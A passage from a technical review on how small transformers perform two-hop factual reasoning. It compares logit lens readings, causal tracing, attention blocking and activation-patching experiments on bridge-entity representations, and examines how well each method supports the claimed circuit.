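From these numbers, Ye and colleagues conclude that decodability, their term for readability, does not correlate with the emergence of reasoning. For ID facts, the rates are high in every phase, but the model learns to answer unseen chains only in phase two. The claim is too strong if taken literally, since the rates never fall in any row and all end higher than they began. But the numbers do show that a readable bridge entity is not enough for the model to answer unseen chains. In phase one, the lens gives the right entity for 92.1% of ID facts, while the model fails on most unseen chains.

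But that failure may have nothing to do with the bridge. If the upper layers have not yet learned the second hop, the model will fail even when S[5, r1] clearly represents Bo, so we cannot tell from a reading of the first hop whether the second one works.

Phase two is a better test because the model can now apply a second hop to bridge entities it reaches through ID facts. If it still fails when an OOD fact leads to the bridge entity, the cause is probably the state the first hop produces. Ye and colleagues report no significant difference in readability between the two kinds of bridge entity in this phase, and take this as further evidence that readability does not matter.

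Their own direct readings suggest otherwise. The rates are 98.8% for ID facts and 81.3% for OOD facts, a gap of 17.5 percentage points. Even with only 100 examples in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. It also nearly disappears in phase three, when the model learns to answer these chains. So the direct reading seems to detect something that matters for the second hop.

The full-run readings, where the gap in phase two is only 1.3 points, support Ye and colleagues better. The upper layers can turn nearly every state that comes from an OOD fact into the right name, yet the model still fails to apply a second relation to the same states. Even the direct rate of 81.3% is too high for unreadable bridges alone to explain the failure. Readability tracks the ability to apply a second relation to some extent, but falls well short of explaining it.

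The two readings probably differ because the full run gives the model three more layers to finish the name. A second hop that starts in layer 6 has to use S[5, r1] as it is, so the direct reading is more relevant to it. But later layers can also read S[6, r1] and S[7, r1], so the full-run reading still has some relevance.

The full-run figure of 83.7% in phase one suggests that the first hop may not always have been complete by layer 5. If the model had fitted its atomic facts by that phase, it could answer the corresponding atomic questions almost perfectly. At the position of "teacher", the full run differs from an ordinary atomic question only in that the upper layers receive another head entity's states instead of Ana's. This made the answer wrong for about one OOD fact in six. The upper layers may still have needed information about the head entity to finish the first hop, or the unfamiliar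 states may have disrupted their computation.

### From layer to layer

Zhang and colleagues used the lens to follow a question through all eight layers of their fully trained model. At the position of "teacher", the bridge entity had a high probability by layer 5. At the last position, the probability of "neighbour" began to fall after layer 5, while the probability of the final answer, Cy, began to rise.

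Bo becomes readable before Cy, as one would expect from the staged circuit. But a table that uses the finished state for "Ana, teacher" as part of its key would produce the same order.

The fall of "neighbour" and the rise of Cy are also not independent findings, because lens probabilities add up to 1. When the score for Cy rises, the probability of "neighbour" falls even if the score for "neighbour" stays the same. So the upper layers may be removing "neighbour" from the state or just adding Cy.

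The layer at which the bridge becomes readable also depends on the training data. *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* reports results for models of the same size on the same kind of data. For ID chains, the bridge was readable at layer 3 in a model trained to write the bridge entity before the answer, and at layer 5 in a model trained only on answers. Completing the first hop earlier leaves more layers for the second.

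Zhang and colleagues also looked at two earlier checkpoints. At step 100,000, when the model had begun to generalize to unseen ID chains, the profile already looked like the final model's. At step 3,000, during memorization, however, the final answer had a noticeable probability even though the bridge entity had not clearly formed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was recalling answers directly at that stage.

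Step 3,000 probably comes before Wang and colleagues' flat curve begins, since their model took at least about 14,000 steps to fit its training data. That would explain the apparent contradiction between this result and their curve, in which Bo ranks high from the start of grokking.

However, steps are not directly comparable between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues used batches of 4,096 examples (1,024 on each of four processors), eight times as many as Wang and colleagues. Their 3,000 steps therefore amount to about 39 passes through the data, whereas 14,000 of Wang and colleagues' steps amount to 23. Zhang and colleagues' checkpoint is much earlier by number of weight updates but later by number of examples, and both quantities affect how far training has progressed.

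The model's answers to atomic questions limit more firmly what an unclear bridge can mean. If the model could already answer at step 3,000 that Ana's teacher was Bo, then Bo ranked first at S[8, r1], whatever the middle layers looked like. The unclear bridge can then mean only that Bo became readable above layer 5. If the model could not yet answer this, the checkpoint is earlier in training than Wang and colleagues' first measurement. Zhang and colleagues report that the bridge entity's layer shifts only during the early memorization stage and then stays fixed, which fits either possibility.

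The measures differ too. Zhang and colleagues plotted probabilities, and a token can rank first with a low probability. If Bo has a probability of 4% and about 2,200 other tokens share the rest equally, each of them gets about 0.04%. Bo then has a perfect reciprocal rank but would hardly be visible on a plot of probabilities.

The findings are compatible if the lower layers learn the first hop while the model is still memorizing. The bridge entity would then be unclear at Zhang and colleagues' first checkpoint, readable for most facts in Ye and colleagues' phase one, and ranked high when Wang and colleagues began measuring, all before the model could answer most unseen chains.

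### A readable bridge and a used one

*Beyond the Training Horizon* treats lens readings as evidence about what a state represents, not about what causes the model's answer, so it combines them with interventions on the same states. In Wang and colleagues' model, for example, Bo was readable at S[5, r1] at the start of grokking, but that state had very little influence on the answer.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found the same separation in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the states at these positions with high accuracy, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

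In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) report a related problem with probes that detect whether a language model represents a statement as true. The internal features that best matched the probe did not necessarily drive the model's behavior, and the researchers had to switch features off to find the ones that did.

In two-hop models, the bridge entity can become readable long before the model answers correctly. He et al. tracked out-of-distribution chains in a transformer that reuses its weights across layers. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. Over the next 200,000 steps, the correct bridge entity became consistently readable with the logit lens, but the model's ability to derive the answer from it stabilized only after a million steps.

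A model can also use a bridge entity that isn't readable. Ye and colleagues trained a model on two-hop chains built from ID facts, without any atomic examples of those facts. They kept the atomic examples of OOD facts, whose answers came from the same set of entities. Early in training, the model could output some of the bridge entities when prompted for them directly. It later lost much of this ability, even as it got better at unseen ID chains.

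Ye and colleagues conclude that the model tends to represent the bridge entity in a form that cannot be decoded. A simpler explanation is that its training did not reward keeping these entities readable. The upper layers need only a state that leads to Bo's neighbour, his employer and so on, and this state need not resemble the output vector for "Bo". In Wang and colleagues' data, by contrast, every first hop is also an atomic question, so the model is trained to output the bridge entity as an answer, which keeps the state similar to that entity's output vector.

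For this reason, a failure to find the bridge entity with the lens is hard to interpret. He and colleagues trained another model on additional chains in which every OOD fact served as a second hop after an ID fact. Its accuracy on OOD chains rose late in training, as in grokking, but the lens did not reveal the bridge entity in its middle layers even when it answered correctly. They call this model "fake grokked" and conclude that it does not use the circuit. The lens alone cannot establish this, because the model might represent the bridge entity in another format. Another test gives their conclusion some support, because the model learned new atomic facts but could not combine them with old ones.

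The logit lens can also detect a bridge entity many layers after the model first represents it. *MicroLens* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, a 34-layer Google language model, on questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" At the word "Dallas", the logit lens ranked Texas among its top five words only from layer 22. A Jacobian lens, which first estimates how the remaining layers would transform the hidden state, did so from about layer 7. Replacing Texas with California in the hidden state at "Dallas" made the model answer Sacramento, so the information there affected the answer.

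In the small models, too, Bo may be present before layer 5 in a form that the logit lens misses. The lens is better at showing that an entity has become readable by a certain layer than at showing when the model first identified it. It also works only on single tokens, so entities with two-token names require an additional method.

The readings don't show how the model stores its facts either. Zhang and colleagues also applied the lens to their model with shared weights, which answered 84% of OOD chains correctly, while the ordinary model's accuracy on those chains stayed near zero. In both models, "neighbour" began to fade and the answer began to rise at layer 6. The lens shows Bo followed by Cy in both, although the models differ in which facts their upper layers can use.

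## What causal tracing shows about the path to the answer

To find out whether the model uses Bo to reach Cy, we have to change the state that represents Bo and see whether the answer changes. Wang and colleagues did this with causal tracing, which measures how often changing one state changes a later one.

### The three runs

Each measurement involves a source state, such as S[5, r1], and a later target state, usually S[8, r2], which gives the answer. Wang and colleagues run the model three times for each question.

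1. In the normal run, the model answers a question from its training set, such as "Ana, teacher, neighbour", and the experimenters record all the states. They examine only checkpoints at which the model has already fitted its training data, so the answer is the correct one, Cy.
2. In the perturbed run, they change one token of the question, the one at the position of the source state. To study S[5, r1], they replace "teacher" with another relation. They pick the replacement at random, on condition that it changes the model's answer, and record all the states again.
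3. In the intervention, they repeat the normal run but overwrite the source state with its counterpart from the perturbed run. The remaining layers compute their results from this mixture, and the experimenters check whether the top token of the target state has changed.

If the target lies below layer 8, the logit lens supplies its top token. Causal strength is the share of questions in which the top token changes. For a source S, a target T and N questions, it is

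strength(S → T) = (1/N) · Σ 1[top(T, S replaced) ≠ top(T, normal run)]

The bracket is 1 when the two tokens differ and 0 when they are the same. A strength of 0 means that replacing the source never changed the target's top token, and 1 means it always did.

Some earlier studies disturbed the input with random noise instead of swapping tokens. Noise can produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training, and a wrong answer is then weak evidence about how the model normally works. Wang and colleagues swapped tokens to avoid this problem.

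### Ana's coach

Suppose Ana's coach is Ivo and Ivo's neighbour is Jun. The normal question, "Ana, teacher, neighbour", has the answer Cy, and the perturbed question, "Ana, coach, neighbour", has the answer Jun. The intervention replaces S[5, r1] in the normal question with S[5, r1] from the perturbed question. The other two states after layer 5, S[5, h] and S[5, r2], stay as they were.

In a model with the staged circuit, S[5, r1] now stands for Ivo, while S[5, r2] still stands for "neighbour". Layers 6 to 8 should look up Ivo's neighbour and output Jun.

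For a table of stored answers, the prediction depends on where the model assembles the lookup key. If the last position has already combined Ana, teacher and neighbour by layer 5, the replacement comes too late to change the answer from Cy. If the upper layers instead read the pair "Ana, teacher" from S[5, r1] and combine it with "neighbour", they would look up "Ana, coach, neighbour" after the replacement.

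| How the model answers | Answer after the replacement | Counts as a change |
|---|---|---|
| Staged circuit | Jun | yes |
| Table, key complete at the last position by layer 5 | Cy | no |
| Table, key completed in layers 6 to 8 | Jun if the table has that entry, otherwise unpredictable | yes |

So causal tracing can distinguish the staged circuit from a table that completes its key early, but not from one that completes it late.

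### What the replacement tests

After layer 5, information about "teacher" can be in only two places, S[5, r1] and S[5, r2]. It can't be in S[5, h], because "teacher" comes after Ana. After the replacement, the two states come from different questions, S[5, r1] from one about Ana's coach and S[5, r2] from one about her teacher.

If the model still answers Cy, S[5, r2] must already have contained enough information about "teacher" to determine the answer. If the answer changes, the layers above 5 still used information from the position of "teacher". The strength of S[5, r1] therefore measures how often the last position still depends on the first relation's position after layer 5.

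The same reasoning shows that some causal strengths are fixed in advance. To study S[5, r2], the experimenters replace "neighbour" with another relation, such as "employer". The states at the two earlier positions don't depend on the last token, so they are identical in the normal and perturbed runs. Once S[5, r2] comes from the perturbed run, all three states after layer 5 match that run, and the model must give the perturbed run's answer. The experimenters chose the new relation so that this answer differs from Cy, so the strength is exactly 1 in any model at any checkpoint.

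This applies to the last position in every layer. It also applies to all three input embeddings, because replacing an embedding is the same as giving the model the perturbed question. We can learn about the circuit only from the states at h and r1 above layer 0.

### A link that grows during grokking

Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on the same 300 training chains that they examined with the logit lens. They measured how much the state at each position in each of layers 1 to 7 influences the final answer. This covers 21 states, 14 of which are informative. They repeated the measurements at checkpoints throughout grokking.

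The link from S[5, r1] to the answer was very weak at the start of grokking and strong by the end. All the strengths changed smoothly and in one direction, so the link formed gradually.

Wang and colleagues show the strengths only as colors on a scale from −1 to 1, so "very weak" could mean 2% or 15%. Sampling error is at most a minor problem, since a share estimated from 300 questions has a standard error of no more than 2.9 percentage points. The group's public code includes the tracing program and links to some saved checkpoints, so other researchers can repeat the measurement.

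The weak link at the start of grokking shows where the memorized answers were. In most of the questions, the model still answered Cy when S[5, r1] came from a different question, so S[5, r2] must have determined the answer. The last position therefore already had the information it needed about "teacher" by layer 5, as a table with an early key would require. This also fits the logit lens result that "neighbour" ranked lower at S[5, r2] at the start of grokking than at the end. By the end, the last position took in the decisive information after layer 5.

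A model with a weak link may still have a staged route. If it has both a stored answer and a staged route for the same chain, then after the replacement the stored answer raises the score of Cy, the staged route raises the score of Jun, and the model outputs whichever has the higher score. A staged route that is always slightly weaker than the stored answer would therefore have a causal strength of 0. Similarly, a strength of 60% could mean that the model uses the staged route for 60% of the chains and stored answers for the rest, or that it uses both for every chain and the staged route is stronger in 60% of them.

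As with the logit lens readings, using training chains means that a change in strength reflects a change in the model's method, not its accuracy. The early model gets most unseen chains wrong, and it would be hard to interpret a change in a wrong answer.

The strengths describe how the model answers questions it has practised, so they don't directly show how it answers new ones. But by the end of grokking, its answers mostly depended on S[5, r1] even for practised chains, which it could have kept answering from memory. The model has no stored answer for an unseen chain, so it would be surprising if that state mattered less there.

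### From nine states to five connections

The diagram of the staged circuit starts with nine states, one for each of the three positions at each of layers 0, 5 and 8. Connecting each state to every state it could influence in the next of these layers gives 12 connections, six from layer 0 to layer 5 and six from layer 5 to layer 8. Wang and colleagues then remove whatever does not contribute to the answer.

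| Step | Reason | Connections left |
|---|---|---|
| Begin with all nine states | | 12 |
| Remove S[8, h] and S[8, r1] | no path leads from them to S[8, r2] | 9 |
| Remove S[5, h] | replacing it has little effect on the answer after grokking | 7 |
| Remove the links from S[0, h] and S[0, r1] to S[5, r2] | changing h or r1 does not affect S[5, r2] after grokking | 5 |

The first removal follows from the architecture and would be the same for any model. The other two depend on measurements. If we replace S[5, h] with a state from a question about Dia, the model usually still answers Cy, so by layer 5 it has already taken the information it uses from Ana's position. If we change Ana or "teacher" in the question itself, S[5, r2] still represents "neighbour".

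The five remaining connections lead from Ana and "teacher" to S[5, r1], from "neighbour" to S[5, r2], and from both states to the answer. With the other links gone, all five are necessary, because the answer depends on all three tokens and each token has only one route left.

This also means that two of the main findings, the strong link from S[5, r1] and the insensitivity of S[5, r2], are largely the same fact measured at two places. If S[5, r2] contained no information about "teacher", replacing S[5, r1] would make all three states match the perturbed run, and the link's strength would have to be exactly 1. The two findings can still be checked against each other, because a strength clearly below 1 at the end of grokking would mean that some information about "teacher" had reached S[5, r2] early.

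Causal tracing detects only changes in a state's top token, so "neighbour" could remain the top token at S[5, r2] while the rest of the vector changed with Ana or "teacher". This measure alone therefore doesn't justify calling the state "not affected". The strong link from S[5, r1] suggests that any such changes rarely determine the answer.

The elimination starts from layers 0, 5 and 8, and a different middle layer could also change the diagram. At layer 2, the position of Ana might still matter because the first hop is not finished. At layer 7, the last position might already contain the necessary information from Bo. The diagram shows the layer where the division is clearest, and the computation before and after it may be spread over several layers.

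Causal tracing doesn't produce a staged circuit for every task. When Wang and colleagues traced the models that compare two entities, the state at the second entity after layer 5 did not depend on the first entity. The links to the answer that grew during grokking came from the first entity's state at layer 5 and from a state at layer 7 that held the possible answers, such as "younger" and "older". This makes it less likely that the two-stage diagram is just a product of the method.

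### Swaps without a true answer

Ana's coach was a convenient example because the perturbed question had a true answer. Most random swaps would not have one. Each entity has only 20 of the 200 relations, so a relation drawn at random from the other 199 belongs to Ana with a probability of 19/199, or about 9.5%. Even if Ana does have a coach, that person must also have a neighbour, and only about a tenth of the entities have that relation. The chance that a random swap gives a question with a true answer is about

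19/199 × 1/10 ≈ 1%

Wang and colleagues require the swap to change the model's prediction, but their description of the method does not require the new question to have a true answer. That requirement would have been hard to meet for every chain. Ana has 19 other relations, and each has about a one in ten chance of leading to an entity that has a neighbour through the second relation. The chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁹, or about 13.5%, so about 40 chains in a random sample of 300 would have had no valid replacement for the first relation. Wang and colleagues don't mention excluding any chains for this reason, which suggests that they allowed swaps without a true answer, though it doesn't prove it.

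If they did, most perturbed runs used a query like "the neighbour of Ana's landlord" when the data contain no landlord for Ana. The lower layers still produce a vector at the position of "landlord", and the model still outputs a token, but training has not determined what that vector should be. It might resemble a random entity, a mixture of several, or no entity at all. Putting it into the normal run could change the answer merely by removing Bo or by disrupting the upper layers. This would bring back some of the unfamiliar input that token swaps were meant to avoid, although the individual tokens would still be familiar.

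This objection does little to undermine the finding of a weak link at the start of grokking. Even if the experimenters often replaced S[5, r1] with a strange vector, the model kept giving the right answer, which is good evidence that it hardly used that state. The strong link at the end is more open to doubt, because a strange vector might change the answer even in a model that does not normally read an entity from that state.

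However, the same kind of swap had little effect earlier in training. The objection could explain the whole increase only if the upper layers became easier to disturb during grokking without making more use of S[5, r1]. The simpler explanation, that they came to rely on S[5, r1], seems more likely.

Restricting the test to valid swaps would remove the doubt but leave a smaller or specially selected sample. Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by using random functions for both hops, with a value for every pair of tokens. In their variant of causal tracing, they replace both tokens of the first hop with a pair that has a different bridge value. They also measure the size of the effect instead of counting how often the top token changes, so they can detect shifts too small to change the answer.

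### Cutting attention

Zhang and colleagues later ran a test that needs no second question. Without replacing any of the model's states, they blocked the last position from attending to an earlier one in three consecutive layers. They then moved this three-layer window up through the network and measured how often the model still answered correctly.

For two-hop questions, they blocked attention from r2 to r1. In Ana's question, this meant the last position could not attend to the position of "teacher" in those layers, though it could still attend to Ana's. For atomic questions such as "Bo, neighbour", they blocked attention from the relation to the entity.

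| Question | Blocked attention | Window in the lower layers | Window in layers 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, teacher, neighbour | from "neighbour" to "teacher" | almost no effect | accuracy close to zero |
| Bo, neighbour | from "neighbour" to "Bo" | much lower accuracy | minor effect |

In two-hop questions, the last position can get information about "teacher" only by reading that word's position, because Ana's position comes before it and so cannot contain that information. Blocking this reading in layers 6 to 8 leaves the last position with only what it had read by layer 5. Accuracy is then close to zero, so what it had read by layer 5 is not enough. A model with a table whose key was complete by layer 5 should have kept answering correctly.

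We would expect this timing if the computation at the last position depends on first identifying Bo, who can be decoded at the position of "teacher" by layer 5. Looking up the answer in a table would not require that step, so it would give no reason to expect the delay.

The result for atomic questions shows that the model retrieves the same fact, (Bo, neighbour, Cy), in the lower layers when the question names Bo and in the upper layers when it has to find Bo first.

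The atomic questions also serve as a control. Blocking attention in the last three layers in the same way did little harm to the model's answers to these questions. Although the comparison isn't perfect, because an atomic question is one token shorter and the block applies to a different pair of positions, it makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation for the collapse.

Cutting attention and causal tracing both test whether the last position already has what it needs about "teacher" by layer 5. Cutting attention introduces no vector from another question, so it avoids the problem of swaps without a true answer. It also does not use the logit lens, and it counts correct answers instead of changed ones. Zhang and colleagues ran it on a model they had trained themselves, with φ at 7.2 instead of 9.0. Therefore, neither an error in one group's swaps nor a peculiarity of one training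 run could explain both results.

Blocking any three consecutive lower layers leaves accuracy high, but this is weaker evidence than the drop in accuracy from blocking the top window. It shows that no three consecutive lower layers are indispensable. The last position may still read something useful from "teacher" in the lower layers, because blocking three of them leaves the others open. Blocking layers 1 to 5 together would be a stricter test. If accuracy stayed high, the model would not need to pass information from "teacher" to the last position before layer 6.

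Blocking attention at the start of grokking would also be informative. If the early model completes its key at the last position by layer 5, blocking attention in layers 6 to 8 should do little harm to its performance on training chains. The same block should then do more harm as grokking proceeds and the causal strength of S[5, r1] grows.

Zhang and colleagues also injected random Gaussian noise directly into S[5, r1], and accuracy fell, which confirms that the state matters to the answer in their model too. This test is less informative about timing or content than the others, because noise strong enough to destroy a state may also disrupt computations that don't normally depend on it.

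### What a changed answer leaves open

A causal strength counts every changed answer equally. If the staged circuit is right, the state for "Ana, coach" should make the model answer Jun, but a change to an unrelated entity counts just as much. A stricter version would record how often the model gives the expected answer, as later patching experiments do.

Even an answer of Jun would show only that information about the first hop passes through S[5, r1] after layer 5, not what form it takes there. When S[5, r2] contains nothing about "teacher", replacing S[5, r1] is equivalent to asking about Ana's coach, and any model that answers that question correctly will answer Jun.

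Causal tracing also replaces all 768 numbers of a state at once. The vector for "Ana, teacher" may contain Bo's identity along with traces of Ana, "teacher" and anything else the lower layers have computed, so the method cannot show which part the upper layers use. Nor does it show which upper layer reads the state. Layer 6 can read S[5, r1], but replacing that state also changes S[6, r1] and S[7, r1], which layers 7 and 8 can read. A block on layers 6 to 8 covers all three possibilities.

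Wang and colleagues left weak connections out of their diagram without stating a threshold, and they tested states one at a time. Several weak connections might together contribute more than any of them does alone, especially if one can take over when another fails. Testing whether the five remaining connections are sufficient would require disabling all the others at once and checking whether the model still answers correctly. The paper reports no such test, so the diagram shows the main path to the answer but may be incomplete.

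The largest gap is that this test doesn't show whether the upper layers respond to Bo or to the pair of tokens that begins the question. Replacing "teacher" with "coach" changes both the pair and the person it leads to. To separate the two, an experimenter needs a second question that reaches Bo from a different head entity and by a different relation.

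## Moving a bridge entity from one question to another

Causal tracing counts every changed answer as evidence that a state matters, even if the answer changed only because the inserted vector disrupted the upper layers. In a stricter test, the experimenter predicts the one answer the model should give if the inserted state stands for Bo. An answer changed by disruption alone would then usually count against the hypothesis, since a random guess would match the prediction at most about once in 200 attempts.

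Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of this kind, called cross-query semantic patching, in *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, the conference version of their study.

### Bo's friend

The test uses two unrelated questions. Suppose Eli's sister is Fay and Fay's friend is Gus, so the answer to "Eli, sister, friend" is Gus. The experimenters run "Ana, teacher, neighbour" and record S[5, r1], which should represent Ana's teacher, Bo. They then run Eli's question, replace its S[5, r1] with the recorded state, and run layers 6 to 8. If these layers apply "friend" to whoever the inserted state represents, the model must answer with Bo's friend, Hal.

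Only the answer Hal counts as a success. If the model still answers Gus, the last position either already had the necessary information by layer 5 or does not use the state. Any other answer suggests that the transplant disrupted the computation.

In general, the state comes from a question (e1, r1, r2) and goes into a question (e5, r6, r7). Writing r(e) for the entity that relation r leads to from e, the required answer is

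r7(r1(e1))

The relation r2 does not appear in this formula, because S[5, r1] cannot depend on it.

Ye and colleagues tried the transplant at different layers and at all three positions. It succeeded mostly at r1 in the middle layers, and they used S[5, r1] as the bridge entity's state in the rest of their analysis.

The architecture alone largely determines which position can succeed:

| Position of the inserted state | What the run then lacks | Can the model work out Hal? |
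|---|---|---|
| h | "teacher", which comes after Ana | no |
| r1 | nothing it needs | yes, if the state identifies Bo |
| r2 | "friend", which only the overwritten position held | no |

The informative part of the map is therefore how success at r1 varies by layer. At layer 0, the transplant merely turns Eli's question into one about the friend of Eli's teacher. At layer 8, it comes too late to affect the answer. In between, it can work only after the lower layers have identified Bo and before information about Fay reaches the last position. Success in the middle layers shows that this interval exists, as the staged circuit requires.

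### Three settings and a failure

The map in the main text averages three settings, which Ye and colleagues show separately in an appendix. In two of them, the state comes from an ID fact, once in phase two of training, when the model can answer unseen ID chains, and once in phase three, when it can also answer chains with an OOD first hop. In the third, the state comes from an OOD fact in phase three. Success appears in the same region in all three settings, so the average does not hide a failure in one of them.

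In phase one, when the model is still memorizing, success is close to zero at every layer and position, even though the full-run readings of the same state gave the right name for 97.1% of ID facts. So the transplanted state could already produce "Bo" at its own position, but it could not make the last position produce Bo's friend.

The near-zero success rate also suggests that the last position had assembled its key for looking up stored answers by layer 5, which agrees with causal tracing. The training set contained about 38% of all ID chains. If Ye and colleagues paired their questions without regard to the training set, "Ana, teacher, friend" was itself a training chain in about 38% of cases. In those cases, a table of stored answers whose key is completed in the upper layers would have given Hal, because the inserted state identifies "Ana, teacher" and the last position supplies "friend".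 This reasoning assumes that the model had already learned most of its training chains at the checkpoint they tested.

The same calculation limits what we can conclude from successes in later phases. A table completed in the upper layers could still explain some successes with ID sources, but none with OOD sources, because no training chain begins with an OOD fact.

### The same person by another route

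In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a companion test in which the answer should stay the same. They start from a training chain, such as "Ana, teacher, neighbour", and replace S[5, r1] with the state from a different atomic fact that leads to the same entity. If Dia's coach is also Bo, they use the state from "Dia, coach". The model passes if it still answers Cy.

About 20 facts lead to each entity, and on average one of them is OOD. The experimenters therefore have many ID sources for Bo but few OOD ones. With random assignment, about 37% of entities have no OOD fact leading to them, so the OOD version of the test covers only the rest.

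An unchanged answer is weak evidence on its own, because the answer would also stay the same if the model didn't use S[5, r1]. One of the two controls Zhang and colleagues use to rule this out is the Gaussian noise described earlier. The noise lowers accuracy, so the model must use the state.

The other control deals with answers that are already present at the last position. Early in training, S[5, r2] may already contain Cy or a complete key for it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also exchange the state of the second relation for one from another two-hop question with a different answer. The relation itself must stay the same, since otherwise Cy would no longer be correct. If Fay's neighbour is Kim, the state for "neighbour" could come from "Eli, sister, neighbour". The upper layers then work with parts of three questions:

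| State | Taken from | What it can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| S[5, h] | Ana, teacher, neighbour | Ana, but nothing about "teacher" |
| S[5, r1] | Dia, coach | Bo |
| S[5, r2] | Eli, sister, neighbour | "neighbour", and possibly a stored answer, Kim |

No state in this mixture contains both Ana and "teacher", so the model can no longer use a stored answer to the original question. A stored answer at the last position would now produce Kim. To get Cy, the model has to use the state from "Dia, coach". The exchange makes the noise control almost redundant, though noise is still a useful check that the model isn't reaching Cy in some unexpected way.

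With ID sources, a table could still pass whenever "Dia, coach, neighbour" is a training chain. That is again the case about 38% of the time, since Zhang and colleagues used the same ratio of chains to facts. A table can't explain a pass with OOD sources. If (Dia, coach, Bo) is an OOD fact, no training chain begins with "Dia, coach", so the upper layers cannot have stored an answer under that pair. The pair's connection to the trained chains through Bo is that it also leads to Bo.

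This addresses the main gap causal tracing left, because here the opening pair changes while the person stays the same. Success with OOD sources is good evidence that the upper layers respond to Bo's identity. Cross-query patching also shows that they can combine this identity with a second relation from an unrelated question, provided the model has trained on the relevant fact as a second hop.

### Two curves that rise with accuracy

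Zhang and colleagues repeated their test throughout training. Success was low at first with both ID and OOD sources. It then rose with ID sources, at about the same time as accuracy on unseen ID chains. Success with OOD sources rose later, together with accuracy on chains with an OOD first hop and an ID second hop, which was above 80% by the end of training.

A poor choice of layer probably doesn't explain the low success early on. Zhang and colleagues always used layer 5, and the bridge entity might have formed at a different layer while the model was memorizing. Their logit lens readings showed no clear bridge entity at the earliest checkpoint they examined. But Ye and colleagues tested other layers too and found almost no success at any of them in phase one.

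Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gradual alignment of states that represent the same entity drives generalization. The timing fits, but it is weaker evidence of causation than it seems. Once the upper layers no longer use S[5, h] and S[5, r2] represents only the second relation, the mixture in the table above is practically the same as the plain question "Dia, coach, neighbour". If (Dia, coach, Bo) is an OOD fact, this is one of the chains whose accuracy rises late. The patching curve and the accuracy curve then measure nearly the same ability, so they would almost have to rise together.

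The same holds for ID sources, except that some of the resulting questions are training chains and the others are unseen. Agreement between the curves confirms that the upper layers need nothing else from the original question. It doesn't show that accuracy improved because the states had become aligned.

Between the two rises, the model can already find Bo's neighbour when an ID fact leads to Bo, so the upper layers must have learned that second hop. But the model still fails when an OOD fact leads to him. The later improvement must therefore come from a change in the states that OOD facts produce, or from a change in the upper layers that lets them use a wider range of states for Bo. Patching success alone is not enough to tell which change occurred.

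To test for a cause, an experimenter could change the form of the bridge state and see whether accuracy follows. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, did this in a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Their model often had the correct bridge entity readable after the first pass, but the vector did not point fully in the direction of that entity's input embedding. Between the passes, they replaced the state at r1 with a weighted average:

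new state = (1 − α) · old state + α · embedding of the top decoded token

The weight α runs from 0, which leaves the state unchanged, to 1, which replaces it with the embedding. The embedding is normalized as usual. The decoded token comes from the model's own state, so the experimenters do not tell the model who the bridge entity is. Mixing in the embedding closed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy without further training, so the form of the state was part of what had limited the model. The result comes from a looped architecture, so it doesn't show what causes the late rise in an ordinary transformer.

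### Where the state can be used

Both Ye et al. and Zhang et al. put the state for Bo back into the position where a bridge entity normally appears. That state may be useless in other positions. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, moved it into an atomic question instead. In the running example, they took the state at "teacher" in "Ana, teacher" and inserted it at "Bo" in "Bo, neighbour".

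If the model treated this state as equivalent to the name "Bo", it should have answered Cy. It failed completely on OOD chains. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the format mismatch described earlier, between Bo as the result of a first hop and Bo as an input. When they added training examples that map each bridge entity to itself, their models began to answer some OOD chains.

They trained models of the same general type, but on a simpler graph with separate sets of head, bridge and tail entities. The finding still fits the near-zero cosine similarity that Zhang and colleagues measured between the two forms of Bo. The upper layers can use the identity that patching reveals, but the lower layers may not be able to.

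Pretrained language models seem less restricted. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examines models that have learned a changed fact through fine-tuning. These models can state the new fact, but their second hop often still uses the old entity. The experimenters replaced the bridge's hidden state with the one the original model forms when it reads the new entity's name. On 213 questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the editing method, to about 54%. Inserting the hidden state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%.

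So in those models, a state formed by reading a name can serve as a bridge. Lin and colleagues suggest this may be because pretraining on ordinary text teaches models to copy and restate what they read. A model trained only on invented triples doesn't get that practice.

### Which part of the vector matters

Like causal tracing, cross-query patching and same-entity patching move whole vectors, so they don't show which part of the state the upper layers used.

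Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, tried to isolate that part. They used a looped model that Kohli and colleagues had released, which runs a block of four layers six times and answers questions with up to 13 hops. They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that identify an entity from a state, and took from them the directions along which the state varies with the entity. If P is the projection onto these directions, the patched state is

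new state = old state + P(donor state − old state)

The donor question supplies the replacement, and everything outside the chosen directions stays the same. On ten-hop questions, Massoli and colleagues changed a single position at the start of one of the passes and checked whether the final answer followed the donor's chain.

| What they inserted, in passes 2 to 5 | Required answer | Success |
|---|---|---|
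| entity component for a different entity | the donor's | 79–97% |
| entity component for the same entity, reached by another route | the original | 99.57–99.87% |
| whole state for the same entity, reached by another route | the original | 98.33–99.52% |

Patches of the same size along random directions redirected the answer 67.5 to 81.6 percentage points less often. In the first pass, however, random directions gave the donor's answer in about 51% of cases, so the result there is only weak evidence of where the bridge entity's identity lies.

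After patches in the first four passes, the model almost never predicted the new answer before the fifth pass. Meanwhile, the probes detected the next entities on the donor's chain. This suggests that the inserted identity changed the answer by changing the later hops, as one would expect if the model starts another lookup from that identity.

Massoli and colleagues succeeded slightly less often when they moved the whole state than when they moved only the entity component. The rest of the vector may therefore contain some information about the route that occasionally interferes, but the difference is small. They also selected pairs of questions in which the probes had identified the entities with high confidence, which probably raised the success rate.

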